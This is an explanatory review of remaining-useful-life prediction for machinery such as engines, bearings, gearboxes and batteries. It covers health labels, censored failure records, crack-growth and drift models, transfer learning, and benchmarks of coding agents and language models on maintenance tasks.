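In principle, an inspector can check a health estimate on the day the model makes it. A technician can discharge a battery fully and measure its capacity, or take out a bearing and look at the track. The check is sometimes expensive and can destroy the part, as cutting open the Super Puma's planet gears would have done. But fully checking an RUL estimate requires leaving the part in use until it fails.

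*A Multi-Task Targeted Learning Framework for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health* (2026) shows the difference on eight laboratory batteries. The researchers could compare the predicted state of health of one battery, B0007, with the measured values, but they had to leave it out of the RUL results because it never reached the end of its life during the tests.

In operation, the true time to failure routinely goes unobserved, because a planner who believes a forecast removes the part before it fails. Suppose a model predicts that a bearing will last another 100 hours, and mechanics remove it after 60, still working. The operator learns only that the bearing had more than 60 hours left, so the prediction could have been right, too long or too short. If the model had predicted 40 hours, the operator would know that the estimate was too short. Removed parts can therefore reveal overcautious predictions.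 The more dangerous error is a *late prediction*, which gives a part more life than it has, and operators discover it only when a part fails in service.

Yan and colleagues use a rule that allows forecasts to be partly checked without waiting for failures. Today's expected remaining useful life (RUL) should equal one step plus the average expected RUL after that step, with failed parts counted as zero. If an engine's forecast is 50 flights, the forecast after the next flight should average 49, although new evidence may move it up or down for a particular engine. Forecasts that keep rising across a fleet break the rule. But following the rule is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a counter that started at 1,000 and subtracted one after every flight would follow it perfectly until the engine failed, whatever the engine's condition.

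### One simulated engine, labeled twice

Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, trained models on both kinds of output for the same engines. The engines come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation in which each one runs until it fails. For every cycle, the researchers set the RUL label to the number of cycles left or 125, whichever was smaller. They then cut this number at 80, 40 and 10 to make four classes. An engine that fails at cycle 200 would get these labels:

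| Cycle | Cycles really left | RUL label | Class label |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 199 | 125 | Healthy |
| 75 | 125 | 125 | Healthy |
| 119 | 81 | 81 | Healthy |
| 121 | 79 | 79 | Early degradation |
| 159 | 41 | 41 | Early degradation |
| 160 | 40 | 40 | Advanced |
| 190 | 10 | 10 | Critical |

Researchers cap remaining useful life (RUL) because a nearly new engine shows little or no wear, so nobody can tell from its readings whether it has 150 cycles left or 199. A cap of 125 cycles gives both cases the same target value, so the model isn't trained to guess the difference. But a prediction of 125 then means "125 or more", which is of little use to anyone planning a year ahead.

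These classes are derived from the RUL, not from inspecting the engine, so they are just a coarser version of RUL. An engine with 79 cycles left has the same label as one with 41, although it will last almost twice as long. The label then changes between 41 and 40 cycles, even though that single cycle may have caused hardly any wear. The name "healthy" is also misleading, since an engine with 81 cycles left may have been deteriorating for some time.

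Two engines with identical wear would be in the same class today if classes were based on measured health. But one may be about to start flying from dusty desert airports and last 35 more cycles, while the other stays on easier routes and lasts 75. The cutoffs above would label the first engine "advanced" and the second "early degradation", because those labels depend on what happens to the engines later.

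Shamim and colleagues call labels like these derived, and two other datasets in their study show how much this can matter. For a bearing test with no record of when damage began, they put the first 55 percent of the run in the best class and the last 20 percent in the worst. They also made RUL fall in a straight line from 125 to 0. Both labels show only how far through the test the bearing was.

For a hydraulic test rig, the class measured the cooler's actual condition, but the data contained no failure times. The researchers built an RUL value from the conditions of four components, weighting the cooler at 40 percent, a valve at 30, a pump at 20 and an accumulator at 10. With the cooler in its worst condition (scored 10) and the rest perfect (scored 125), the formula gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 125 = 79. This is a health index on an unusual scale and does not mean that anything will fail in 79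 hours or cycles.

The researchers trained one network to predict both health class and remaining useful life (RUL), five times on each dataset from different random starting points. On the engines, the five versions agreed well and averaged 84.12 percent class accuracy. On the bearing, class accuracy ranged from 20.2 to 52.4 percent. On the hydraulic rig, class accuracy stayed between 72.0 and 73.4 percent, but the RUL predictions ranged from moderately better than always guessing the average to much worse.

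Shamim and colleagues suggest that derived labels need more data than measured ones, but present this as a hypothesis because it rests on two small datasets. The bearing results fit it poorly, because both of the bearing's labels were derived, yet its RUL results varied much less than its class results. The RUL results were, however, no better than guessing the average. The researchers also decided when to stop training using only RUL error, which may have made the class results worse.

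### Classification against regression

Machine-learning researchers call predicting a label *classification* and predicting a number *regression*. Shamim and colleagues trained one network to do both tasks on the engines, and also trained the same network for each task separately. The class-only version reached 85.01 percent accuracy, against 84.12 percent for the joint one, and the remaining-life-only version was also slightly better at its task. These gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs. The joint network had the advantage of being smaller, with about 472,000 adjustable parameters against about 923,000 for the two separate networks combined.

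An operator could also apply the cutoffs here to the predicted RUL instead of using a classifier, but a classifier can add probabilities. Suppose it gives an engine a 5 percent chance of being critical, 25 percent of being advanced, 50 percent of being in early degradation and 20 percent of being healthy. If those probabilities are accurate, the engine has a 5 percent chance of failing within 10 cycles, 30 percent within 40 and 80 percent within 80. These are three points on a survival curve, which a single RUL estimate can't provide.

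Other classifiers predict only whether a failure will happen within a fixed period. Jamshidi and colleagues describe one that used computer logs to predict hard-disk failures two days ahead with 73 percent accuracy. Such models have to learn from very few failures among many normal records. To compensate, the researchers in one study gave each failure 100 times the weight of a normal record. The period is chosen before training, so a two-day model can't predict whether a disk will last two weeks.

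Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that regression generally suits predicting RUL, and classification suits predicting failure within a set period. This is sensible advice about matching a method to a need, but it does not establish which method is more accurate, because the studies they reviewed used different machines and measures of success.

In a well-known 2019 battery study, Severson and colleagues tried both on one set of cells. They repeatedly fast-charged and discharged 124 commercial lithium iron phosphate cells, which lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. After 100 cycles, the median cell held 0.2 percent more charge than at the start, so state of health was almost no use for predicting which cells would last. The researchers looked instead at how voltage changed during each discharge.

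The best regression model used the first 100 cycles to predict cycle life with an error of 9.1 percent, or about 73 cycles for a cell that lasts 800. A classifier used only the first five cycles to sort the cells into short-lived and long-lived groups, with an error of 4.9 percent. The two errors are not directly comparable, because the classifier's is the share of cells put in the wrong group, while the regression model's measures how far the predicted lives were from the real ones. The classifier needed much less data because its task was much easier. It was also not assessing health, since every cell was practically new after five cycles.

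One objection, made in *Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches* (2026), is that the two groups don't give a battery's life in years. Another obstacle is how the cells were used. According to *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, the laboratory varied the charging but discharged every cell in the same way, in a chamber at 30°C. A car battery's future use isn't fixed like this. In *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) list wear that depends on use and differences in manufacturing among the main difficulties in predicting battery life.

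Later researchers have continued to predict from very early data. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) made predictions from the first 5, 10 and 20 cycles, and the error fell with each increase in data. In one of its datasets, cells in some groups had nearly equal lives while those in other groups varied widely, so the average life for the type would have poorly predicted the lives of many cells. *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (2026) still uses the 2019 cells as its main data, but for monitoring state of health.

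### Keeping the health estimate separate

A model can produce both outputs by estimating health first and calculating remaining useful life (RUL) from it. But if the model is trained only to predict RUL accurately, the health estimate may no longer measure health. A value labeled "compressor damage" can become whatever number best predicts RUL, and a mechanic who opens the compressor because of it may find nothing wrong.

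Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, designed a model to prevent this. They used 99 engines from N-CMAPSS, a newer NASA simulation based on recorded flight conditions. Their model receives the average of 13 sensors during the cruise part of each flight and works in four stages:

1. It estimates ten health values, the efficiency and flow of each of five components: the fan, the low- and high-pressure compressors, and the low- and high-pressure turbines. Each estimate uses three sensors and 27 readable rules. One rule, for example, gives a value for the high-pressure compressor's efficiency when one temperature is high, one pressure is low and another is medium.
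2. A fixed scale converts the health values into damage for each component, from 0 to 1. The thresholds come from the range of values among deteriorating engines in the training data.
3. The model combines the damage of the components on each of the engine's two shafts.
4. It converts the damage on the two shafts into RUL.

The researchers fitted the first stage to the true health values, which the simulation provides, and then froze it, so only the last two stages learned from RUL. The researchers also withheld the engine's age from the model. Every engine in the simulation fails, so a model that knew the age could predict RUL fairly well without detecting any deterioration.

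To measure how much accuracy the separation loses, Henry and colleagues replaced the fixed damage scale with one fitted to RUL and left the rest of the design unchanged. On engines with several faults at once, the typical error fell from 8.07 to 6.78 cycles. In an engine-by-engine comparison on 11 engines kept out of training, the average difference between the two versions was 2.14 cycles, with a 95 percent interval from 1.13 to 3.34. The separation therefore makes RUL less accurate by one or two cycles. An airline that only wants a removal date might prefer the more accurate version, but it could no longer treat the damage values as evidence about particular components.

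The researchers tested whether the frozen health estimates were correct. For each of the ten health values, they tried all 286 possible sets of three sensors. To pass, an estimate had to follow the true value and stay low when only components on the other shaft were deteriorating. Both values for the high-pressure compressor passed clearly, as did the low-pressure turbine's efficiency. The low-pressure turbine's flow and both values for the high-pressure turbine barely passed. No set of sensors produced a passing estimate for the fan or the low-pressure compressor.

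The high-pressure compressor and turbine share a shaft, and Henry and colleagues did not test whether the model could tell them apart. Even where the model clearly passed, a mechanic could use the result to choose which shaft to investigate, but not yet to decide which of these two components to open.

Fan faults caused the largest errors. When the researchers trained the model without any engines that had only a fan fault and tested it on those engines, the error was 19.59 cycles, compared with roughly 10 to 13 for every other fault type. The damage value rose only part of the way as the fan deteriorated, so predicted RUL stayed near its cap while the engine approached failure, making the predictions late. Henry and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the engine's controls hold fan speed steady during cruise, which leaves only changes in fuel flow and temperature that other faults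 also cause.

They argue that a user who saw the stalled damage value would at least realize that the model had missed something, whereas an ordinary network would give only the overestimated RUL. That is plausible, but they did not test it with maintenance staff, who might instead think that the damage had stopped growing.

All these results come from simulated engines that deteriorate continuously and are never repaired. The researchers also capped RUL, which lowers the reported error, and one step in preparing the data used the engine's total life, which an airline would not know. An airline also doesn't have true health values for every flight and would have to get them from inspection records and workshop reports, which the Super Puma's operators and manufacturer often lacked.

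### Matching the output to the decision

Present health is usually enough to decide whether to stop a machine immediately. If a bearing's vibration passes a safe limit, the operator should shut the machine down whether the model predicts failure in three hours or thirty. A measured limit is also easier to check than a forecast. A forecast is needed when a fault is harmless now but could become dangerous before anyone can stop the machine. For example, if a helicopter about to fly far out to sea has a cracked gear, the crew needs to know the probability that the gear will fail before the helicopter lands.

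To decide when to order a new gearbox that takes six weeks to arrive, a buyer needs the probability that the old one will fail within six weeks. A classifier trained for that period can provide it. If delivery times vary, a survival curve is better because the buyer can read off the risk for any period.

Planning a shutdown means choosing between dates, and a planner can't use a label such as "degrading" to compare stopping in three weeks with stopping in nine. An RUL estimate helps, but the planner also needs to know how likely the machine is to reach each date without failing, so the survival curve is again the most useful output.

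Warranties involve two separate decisions. When a customer claims that a battery has lost too much capacity, the manufacturer should compare the battery's measured present state of health, not a forecast, with the contract. When setting the length of the warranty, the manufacturer needs to estimate what share of batteries will fall below the promised capacity each year under likely customer use. This requires survival curves in years, because neither a health class nor a count of laboratory cycles is enough.

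Estimating both health and RUL makes sense when the same people must decide what to repair and when. Technicians can also check health estimates during ordinary maintenance, which can reveal a bad model long before enough parts have failed to test the RUL predictions. If the two estimates conflict, as when damage rises but RUL stays at its cap, the operator should inspect the part before relying on the more optimistic one.

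Some operators have data for only a health class or only a time to failure. Without failure times, they can still monitor health, but they should not convert the result into hours. If they have failure times but no inspections, they can predict remaining useful life (RUL) and group it into ranges. They should label these ranges with the time left, such as "11 to 40 cycles left", because a label like "advanced degradation" would suggest that someone had inspected the part.

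## Building a predictor from scarce failure records

A model that predicts remaining useful life (RUL) learns most from machines that ran until they failed, but owners seldom let important machines fail. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Wang, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) notes that airlines take most engines out of service before a catastrophic failure. Most field records are therefore *censored*, meaning that they end with a repair, a replacement or a machine that is still running, and the time to failure is unknown.

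### Records that end before the failure

Dropping the censored records and averaging the rest underestimates how long equipment lasts. Suppose a plant installs ten identical gearboxes and replaces any that reach 1,000 hours. Four fail early, at 300, 500, 700 and 900 hours, and mechanics remove the other six in working order. The four failures average 600 hours, which is far too short an estimate for the whole group because it leaves out the six gearboxes that lasted longest. Counting the six removals as failures gives 840 hours, which is still too short because those gearboxes were still working when they were removed.

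A *survival likelihood* uses all ten records correctly. The likelihood is the probability a model gives to what actually happened, and the analyst looks for the model that makes it largest. A gearbox that failed at time t contributes the probability density of failing at t. A gearbox removed at time t contributes only the probability of lasting at least that long. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, these terms are λe^(−λt) and e^(−λt), and multiplying all ten gives

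L(λ) = λ⁴ e^(−8,400λ)

where 8,400 is the total number of hours the ten gearboxes ran. L is largest when λ = 4/8,400, which means an average life of 2,100 hours. With that average, 62 percent of gearboxes should reach 1,000 hours, and 60 percent did. With an average of 600 hours, only 19 percent would have.

The estimated average life of 2,100 hours depends on the assumption of a constant failure rate. No gearbox ran past 1,000 hours, so the data can't show whether they would all have worn out at 1,200. The model is much more trustworthy for the first 1,000 hours than for the average life.

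The calculation also assumes that a removed gearbox was in no worse condition than others of its age. That is true if mechanics remove gearboxes on a fixed schedule. But if vibration alarms prompted the six removals and each gearbox was 50 hours from failure, the true average life would be 870 hours, while the formula would still give 2,100. Statisticians call this kind of condition-dependent removal *informative censoring*, and predictive maintenance causes it because it aims to remove the machines in the worst condition. Adding the vibration readings to the model can reduce the bias, but only if some machines with similar readings stayed in service.

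Neural networks have a more basic difficulty with censored records, which lack the usual training label, the time from a sensor reading to the failure. Yan and colleagues address this with *temporal-difference learning*, which turns their rule about successive forecasts into a training method. If a record covers four flights of an engine and the model forecasts 60 more at the end of the record, the training target for the start is 4 + 60 = 64 flights. Early in training, the forecast of 60 may be badly wrong. But some records do contain a failure, and over many rounds of training the information from them spreads to progressively earlier stages of wear.

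To test this, the researchers cut simulated engine histories from C-MAPSS into short anonymous pieces. They compared their method with the same network trained only on the pieces that included a failure. On the hardest of the four C-MAPSS subsets, with half the pieces available, their method's average error was 21 percent of an engine's life, against 61 percent for the comparison network. On the easiest subset, also with half the pieces, the two errors were almost equal. The researchers drew the pieces at random, so the experiment does not cover informative censoring. They also chose the models' settings by their error on the test engines, which makes both methods look more accurate than they are.

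### Failures that maintenance prevents

As a predictive maintenance program improves, its failure data tend to get worse, because engineers remove more parts before they fail. Suppose 100 gearboxes in a fleet develop faults and a model catches 90 of them in time. The records will show ten failures without warning and 90 removals, and nobody will know when the removed gearboxes would have failed. Someone who counted only the failures would conclude that the model never works. If engineers retrained it on those ten failures, it would learn from the least typical faults in the fleet.

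Dismantling the removed parts recovers some of the missing information, because the condition mechanics find can serve as a label for a health model. That condition seldom shows how many more hours a part would have lasted, but an engineer with a good equation for crack growth can estimate them.

A rig test can measure those hours. Engineers run the removed part on a test stand, where its failure can't hurt anyone, until it fails. The result applies to the loads and lubrication of the test stand, which may differ from those in service. Removing and refitting the part may also change how it wears.

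Where a failure would be cheap and harmless, the owner can leave some suspect parts in service to see whether they fail. If a computer picks one in ten of the suspect parts at random, each part picked counts as ten in later calculations. The choice has to be random because a supervisor would probably pick the parts that looked healthiest.

The same approach can find faults that the model misses. Suppose 1,000 pumps have raised no alarm, and engineers open 50 at random and find damage in two. The best estimate is that 40 of the 1,000 are damaged, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 137. Inspecting a sample gives only a rough estimate, but it is better than waiting for the pumps to fail.

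### The public datasets

Failures in the field are scarce, so most researchers develop their models on a few public datasets. The counts below come from Wang and colleagues and from *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026), which compares prediction methods on 24 datasets.

| Dataset | Machines | Number of units | Measurements |
|---|---|---:|---|
| C-MAPSS | Simulated jet engines | 709 for training, 707 for testing | 21 sensors, in cruise |
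| N-CMAPSS | Simulated jet engines | 9 to 15 in each of three widely used subsets | 20 channels, over whole flights |
| IMS | Real bearings (the Cincinnati tests) | 4 | Vibration |
| PRONOSTIA | Real bearings, worn out quickly on purpose | 17 | Vibration |
| XJTU-SY | Real bearings (the Xi'an tests) | 15 | Vibration |

C-MAPSS has four subsets, FD001 to FD004, each with one or six operating conditions and one or two types of fault. The training engines run to failure, while the test engines' records stop before failure and their true remaining life is supplied separately. Each cycle is labelled with the number of cycles left until failure, and researchers often cap this number. According to Salinas-Camus and colleagues, most papers use only FD001, which has one condition and one fault. They object that operators don't have a hundred complete histories to train on, and that a simulator simplifies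 the engine. N-CMAPSS adds climb and descent and models deterioration in more detail, but it has far fewer engines.

The usual label for the bearings is the time left until the end of the test. The Xi'an tests ended when vibration reached a preset limit. Park and Bae (2026), in *Local-Global Feature Mixer and Trend-Guided Consistent Learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, object that labels that fall in a straight line track elapsed time and may not match the bearing's condition.

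These datasets also leave out much of what happens to a machine in service. Nobody repairs the engines or replaces their sensors partway through, or removes a unit early because it looks suspicious. The bearings run on test stands, away from the vibration of a larger machine. A model can therefore do well on all five datasets without being trained or tested on the kind of records that maintenance departments mostly have.

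### Starting from an equation

An engineer with few failure records can start from an equation for the damage. For fatigue cracks the standard one is *Paris's law*, named after the engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and da/dN is the growth per cycle. Engineers measure the constants C and m by growing cracks in samples of the material. ΔK describes how strongly each cycle pulls at the tip of the crack. It equals YΔσ√(πa), where Δσ is the range of stress in a cycle and Y depends on the shape of the part and the crack. A longer crack has a larger ΔK, so it grows faster.

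The engineer predicts the remaining life by adding up the cycles the crack will take to grow from its present length to its critical length. Suppose m is 4 and Y is constant. The growth per cycle is then proportional to a², and the number of cycles needed to grow from a₁ to a₂ is proportional to 1/a₁ − 1/a₂. This difference is 0.5 for growth from 1 to 2 mm and 0.4 for growth from 2 mm to a critical length of 10 mm. If the crack took 10,000 cycles to grow from 1 to 2 mm, it will take only 8,000 to grow the remaining 8 mm.

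Small errors in the inputs can greatly change the estimate of remaining life. If the crack is actually 2.5 mm long, the part has 6,000 cycles left, not 8,000. If future stresses are 10 percent higher than expected, the crack grows 1.1⁴ = 1.46 times as fast, and the remaining life falls from 8,000 cycles to about 5,500. Often the engineer can't measure the crack at all. The one that destroyed the Norwegian Super Puma's gearbox grew beneath the surface of a gear inside a sealed case.

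Many other kinds of wear have no equation as good as this, but monitoring may still supply a condition indicator that rises with the damage. A *Wiener process* treats the indicator as drifting upward at an average rate μ, with random ups and downs whose size depends on σ:

X(t) = x + μt + σB(t)

In this formula, x is the present reading and B(t) is a random walk with mean zero and variance t. The part fails when X first reaches the threshold D, and the time until then is the *first-passage time*. Its mean, the expected RUL, is (D − x)/μ, and its variance is (D − x)σ²/μ³.

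Suppose the indicator is at 0.6, the threshold is 1, and the indicator has been rising by 0.004 an hour. The expected RUL is 0.4/0.004 = 100 hours. If σ is 0.02, the standard deviation is 50 hours, so a failure after 60 hours would not be unusual. The engineer estimates μ from the average rise in past readings and σ from the scatter around it. This requires only one machine's history and a threshold, although setting the threshold usually requires data from earlier failures.

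The model's predictions are wrong when future drift differs from past drift. Once a spall starts to spread, the indicator may rise twice as fast, leaving the bearing 50 hours instead of 100. The model adjusts only after several readings at the faster rate, so it tends to predict failure too late when damage accelerates. A temporary dip in the indicator, like the one when the Cincinnati bearing's rough edges wore smooth, pushes the predicted failure even later.

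### Learning from complete histories

An operator with complete histories of failed machines can use *trajectory matching*, which searches those histories for stretches similar to the present machine's indicator so far. Suppose a pump's last 50 hours closely resemble one old pump 120 hours before it failed and another 80 hours before. The predicted time to failure is the average, 100 hours, or 110 if the first match is good enough to count three times as much as the second. The method learns no equation, so a technician can check the match against the old records. It fails when the library contains nothing similar, for instance because the machine has a new kind of fault. The program still returns the closest match unless someone has set a limit on how poor a match may be.

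A neural network replaces the library with a formula fitted to all the histories at once. Developers cut each history into overlapping *sliding windows*. A typical window for C-MAPSS holds readings from 14 sensors over 30 consecutive cycles, or 420 numbers, and its label is the RUL at the end of the window. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between its outputs and the labels. The trained network then takes a new window and estimates the RUL in cycles.

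The three common designs handle the window differently:

- A *convolutional* network slides small filters along the readings. Each filter is a set of weights that responds to a short pattern, such as a sudden rise, wherever it occurs.
- A *recurrent* network, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, reads one time step after another and updates an internal memory as it goes.
- A *transformer* compares every time step with every other and learns which comparisons matter. This lets it connect distant events directly, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length.

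Sliding windows make a dataset look much bigger than it is. Wang and colleagues list 17,731 training samples for FD001, but they come from only 100 engines, and neighboring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles. A network trained on these 100 failures can learn little about faults or flight conditions that are absent from the data. It still produces a prediction for unfamiliar readings, and that prediction may look reasonable.

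Some networks forecast the condition indicator instead, and the predicted failure is the point where the forecast crosses the threshold. Such a network usually predicts one step, takes the result as a new reading, and predicts the next. Park and Bae explain that small errors build up because the network learns from real readings but then runs on its own output. The forecast can flatten out and never reach the threshold, which leaves no RUL to report. They included long forecasts in the training and penalized those that lost the upward trend, which made predictions more stable on PRONOSTIA and the Xi'an bearings. However, they trained the indicator itself to rise in a straight line from 0 at the start of each test to 1 at the end, so their objection to labels that follow the clock partly applies to their own method.

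### How the families cope with few failures

Salinas-Camus and colleagues compared three kinds of model on FD001, using 64 engines for training and 16 for testing. The first was an LSTM, and the second was a hidden semi-Markov model related to the model in the bearing study. If an engine passes through the early states quickly, this second model predicts shorter stays in the later ones. The third was a form of trajectory matching with a *particle filter*. It starts with 150 candidate curves based on the most similar past engines and gives more weight to those that fit each new reading.

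The researchers then repeated the training with only two engines. In a separate experiment, they tested the models on FD003, where some engines have a fan fault that never occurs in FD001. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in cycles, which weight large misses more heavily.

| Model | 64 training engines | 2 training engines | New fault in the test engines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM | 38.05 | 59.86 | 94.32 |
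| Hidden semi-Markov | 34.48 | 38.99 | 81.88 |
| Matching with particle filter | 24.05 | 132.21 | 109.52 |

Matching was the most accurate method with a full library and by far the least accurate with only two engine histories. Its accuracy improved quickly as the library grew, and with nine or more engines it consistently beat the semi-Markov model. The semi-Markov model lost little accuracy with two engines, probably because its fixed structure leaves it less to learn. The new fault more than doubled the error of all three methods.

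The ranking in the table is less firm than it looks. Every model received data from a single sensor, which kept the comparison equal but prevented the LSTM from combining many sensors, its main strength. The researchers gave the semi-Markov model seven states because nine took too long to train, but with nine its error on the full data fell from 34.48 to 22.68, slightly better than matching. The results with two engines must also depend heavily on which two were used. Still, they are a good reason for an operator with only a few recorded failures to try a simple statistical model before a deep network.

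Another way to manage with few failures is to use a *hybrid* model, which combines an equation with data. In the crack example, Paris's law predicted that growing from 2 to 2.5 mm would take 2,000 cycles. Suppose inspectors find that it took only 1,000. A hybrid model can keep the form of the law and double its growth constant, which cuts the remaining life from 6,000 cycles to 3,000. In another kind of hybrid, a network learns a correction to the equation's output. If machines in salty air have lasted 80 percent as long as predicted, the network learns to reduce forecasts for such machines by 20 percent. Developers can also penalize a network during training whenever its output implies that damage has healed.

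These models take the equation's inputs plus any sensor data the correction uses, and again output an RUL. Park and Bae note that physical knowledge can rule out implausible forecasts when data are scarce or noisy, but that these models still require a lot of expertise. They also inherit the equation's mistakes. A model built around crack growth will mispredict the life of a corroding part, and a rule that a part's condition can't improve will cause errors after an unrecorded repair.

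### Moving a model to another machine

An operator who lacks failure records for one machine might borrow them from others. For example, a factory may have records for one type of pump but none for another. In a review of artificial intelligence methods for detecting anomalies and predicting RUL, Gazali (2025) identifies poor generalization across equipment and operating conditions as one of the field's main problems.

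The simplest remedy is *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a network on the machines with many failures (the source) and then continue training it on a few labeled examples from the new machines (the target). This requires some of the new machines to have failed. If none have, developers can use *unsupervised domain adaptation*, which needs only sensor readings from the new machines. The network has an encoder, which turns readings into features, and a predictor, which turns features into an RUL. Developers train the encoder to produce similar features for both groups, so that a predictor trained on the source may also work on the target.

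Developers can measure the difference between the two sets of features, for example between their averages, and add it to the error that training reduces. Adversarial methods train a second network to identify which group each set of features came from, and train the encoder to make this identification harder. Wang and colleagues consider adversarial methods better at handling complicated differences but harder to train.

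Making the groups look alike can do harm. Suppose the source engines range from new to failed, while the target airline replaces its engines early and so has data only from healthy ones. If training forces the overall features to match, some healthy target engines will get the features of worn-out source engines. Some methods therefore match engines only with others in similar condition, but they first have to guess the condition of the target engines.

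Wang and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods with the same convolutional network, running each five times. For C-MAPSS, they trained on each of the four subsets and tested on each of the others, for 12 transfers. For N-CMAPSS, they used three subsets, for six transfers. The table gives the average error in cycles for some of the methods.

| Method | C-MAPSS | N-CMAPSS |
|---|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 36.41 | 23.98 |
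| DDC (matches feature averages) | 22.89 | 17.55 |
| HoMM (matches more complex statistics) | 40.95 | 20.03 |
| ConsDANN (adversarial) | 22.06 | 15.75 |
| CADA (adversarial) | 21.90 | 19.85 |

CADA did best on C-MAPSS, cutting the average error by 40 percent, and a different method did best on N-CMAPSS, cutting it by 34 percent. The simple DDC method came within one cycle of CADA on C-MAPSS. Adaptation sometimes made predictions worse. HoMM did worse on C-MAPSS than no adaptation, and CADA raised the error on one N-CMAPSS transfer from 25.86 to 29.10 cycles.

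On another N-CMAPSS transfer, the model without adaptation beat all eight adaptation methods. The review's text describes the same outcome for the transfer from FD001 to FD002, but its results show DDC slightly ahead, with an error of 16.02 cycles against 17.20 without adaptation. Wang and colleagues suggest that adaptation helps little when the two groups are already similar, and that it may match noise instead of signs of wear.

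An airline without failures in its new fleet could not run this comparison, so it would not know whether adaptation had helped or which method to trust. The experiments also tested adaptation only between simulated engines with the same sensors, so they provide little evidence about the bigger step from a simulator to a real engine. Wang and colleagues write that companies have adapted models to other fleets and new engine variants, but they name no company and give no error figures.

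### Models trained on other kinds of data

Time-series *foundation models* take borrowing further, because developers train one large network on many unrelated series. The network then forecasts a new series from that series' own history, and the forecast is called *zero-shot* if the network had no training on that series. According to *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), three such models beat every statistical and neural method listed beside them on a general forecasting benchmark.

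But predicting a temperature sensor's next readings differs from predicting when a machine will fail, because the readings alone don't show where failure begins. *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the foundation model Chronos-2 only to extract features, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small network to estimate RUL from those features. On real sensor data from two types of industrial device, this approach outperformed recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks and a decision-tree method, and it improved further with longer sensor histories. The small network had far fewer weights to learn, but it still needed labeled failures.

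Chen and colleagues report less favorable results. They tested AutoML, which is software that automatically tries many standard models, and foundation models fine-tuned for each task. Neither came close to coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs and which got the best results.

Each agent received a task description and labeled data from some of the machines, and had two hours to build a working predictor. The researchers then ran the predictor on machines the agent had never seen. Seven of the 24 datasets involved predicting remaining or total life, and the others covered tasks such as fault diagnosis and battery capacity. The score is the percentage of a simple baseline's error that the predictor removed, so a score of 50 means the predictor had half the baseline's error. In runs from September and October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0, Kimi K3 39.7,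 DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 36.1 and GPT-6 Luna 30.8. The foundation models and AutoML scored below 20.

The agents also did well against published methods. Chen and colleagues made 30 implementations of 20 such methods on four datasets, and only six beat Astra's own design. However, the best published methods won on two of the datasets.

Astra led AutoML by 24 points on five less-known public datasets and by 23 points on the famous ones. This suggests that its lead did not come from memorizing the datasets, although it could name 22 of the 24 from their documentation. Another experiment suggests that what the agents learned from the data during the task mattered. The researchers had agents write their designs as plans of a few hundred words, which another agent then carried out. When the planners had worked with the data, the stronger agent's plans led to scores 6 to 13 points higher than the weaker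 agent's. When they had seen only the task description and the file layout, the difference was about 1.5 points.

A plant that uses such an agent may get a poor predictor. Nearly one in ten of Astra's predictors was worse than the simple baseline, and two runs of the same agent could differ by more than 30 points on one dataset. The score counts results below zero as zero, which hides how bad the worst predictors were. When the researchers let scores fall to −100, Kimi K3 moved ahead of Astra, 37.7 to 33.8, although the gap is within the noise. Plants that can't send their data outside would need to run a smaller model on their own computers, and the two that Chen and colleagues tested scored only 16.5 and 14.3.

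Agents make it much easier to build a separate model for each machine, which reduces the need for one model that works everywhere. But they do not solve the shortage of failure records. The agents in this test received labeled examples for every task, and an agent given only censored records would lack the same information a human engineer would.

### Answering maintenance questions

Other tests of language models measure whether a model can help maintenance staff find information, choose tools and plan work. *PHM-Bench* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring models on maintenance knowledge, on writing and recommending algorithms, and on planning. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel and Zhou, 2025) contains more than 140 human-written questions about industrial equipment. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, now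 an old model, completed at most about 65 percent of those tasks. A model could answer all such questions correctly and still be unable to predict how long a particular bearing will last.

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to forecasting. It gave agents 99 maintenance problems and 39 software tools, including programs that calculate RUL. The best agent solved 80.8 percent of the problems. Most of its failures came from using the tools in the wrong order or stopping too soon. When agents had to find the right dataset themselves, their success rate fell by 21.3 percentage points.

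For five battery problems, the researchers also replaced the tools with a system that retrieved relevant text. The agent solved all five problems in all three attempts with the tools, but only one in all three with the text. Five problems are very few, but the result makes sense because an RUL has to be calculated, and reading about similar batteries doesn't do that.

The researchers warn that some of the reference answers for remaining useful life (RUL) came from the same algorithms that the agents could call as tools. In those cases, an agent that ran the right algorithm was scored as correct even if the algorithm would have been wrong about a real machine, so the 80.8 percent success rate doesn't mean that four in five forecasts were right.

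Language models can also make the forecast themselves. Dimidov and Frank (2026), in *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, retrieved similar past sensor histories, much as in trajectory matching, and gave them as examples to models that can read both text and images. This lowered the error of every model they tested, by an amount that depended on the model's capability. They still consider the approach limited for practical use. It also needs records from machines that ran to failure, which most operators lack.

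## Testing predictions before use

A coding agent can now build a predictor in two hours, but finding out whether it works on a new machine is harder. A test is informative only if the held-back records differ from the training data as much as records from a new machine would. Many published studies do not meet this condition, so their scores can be badly wrong.

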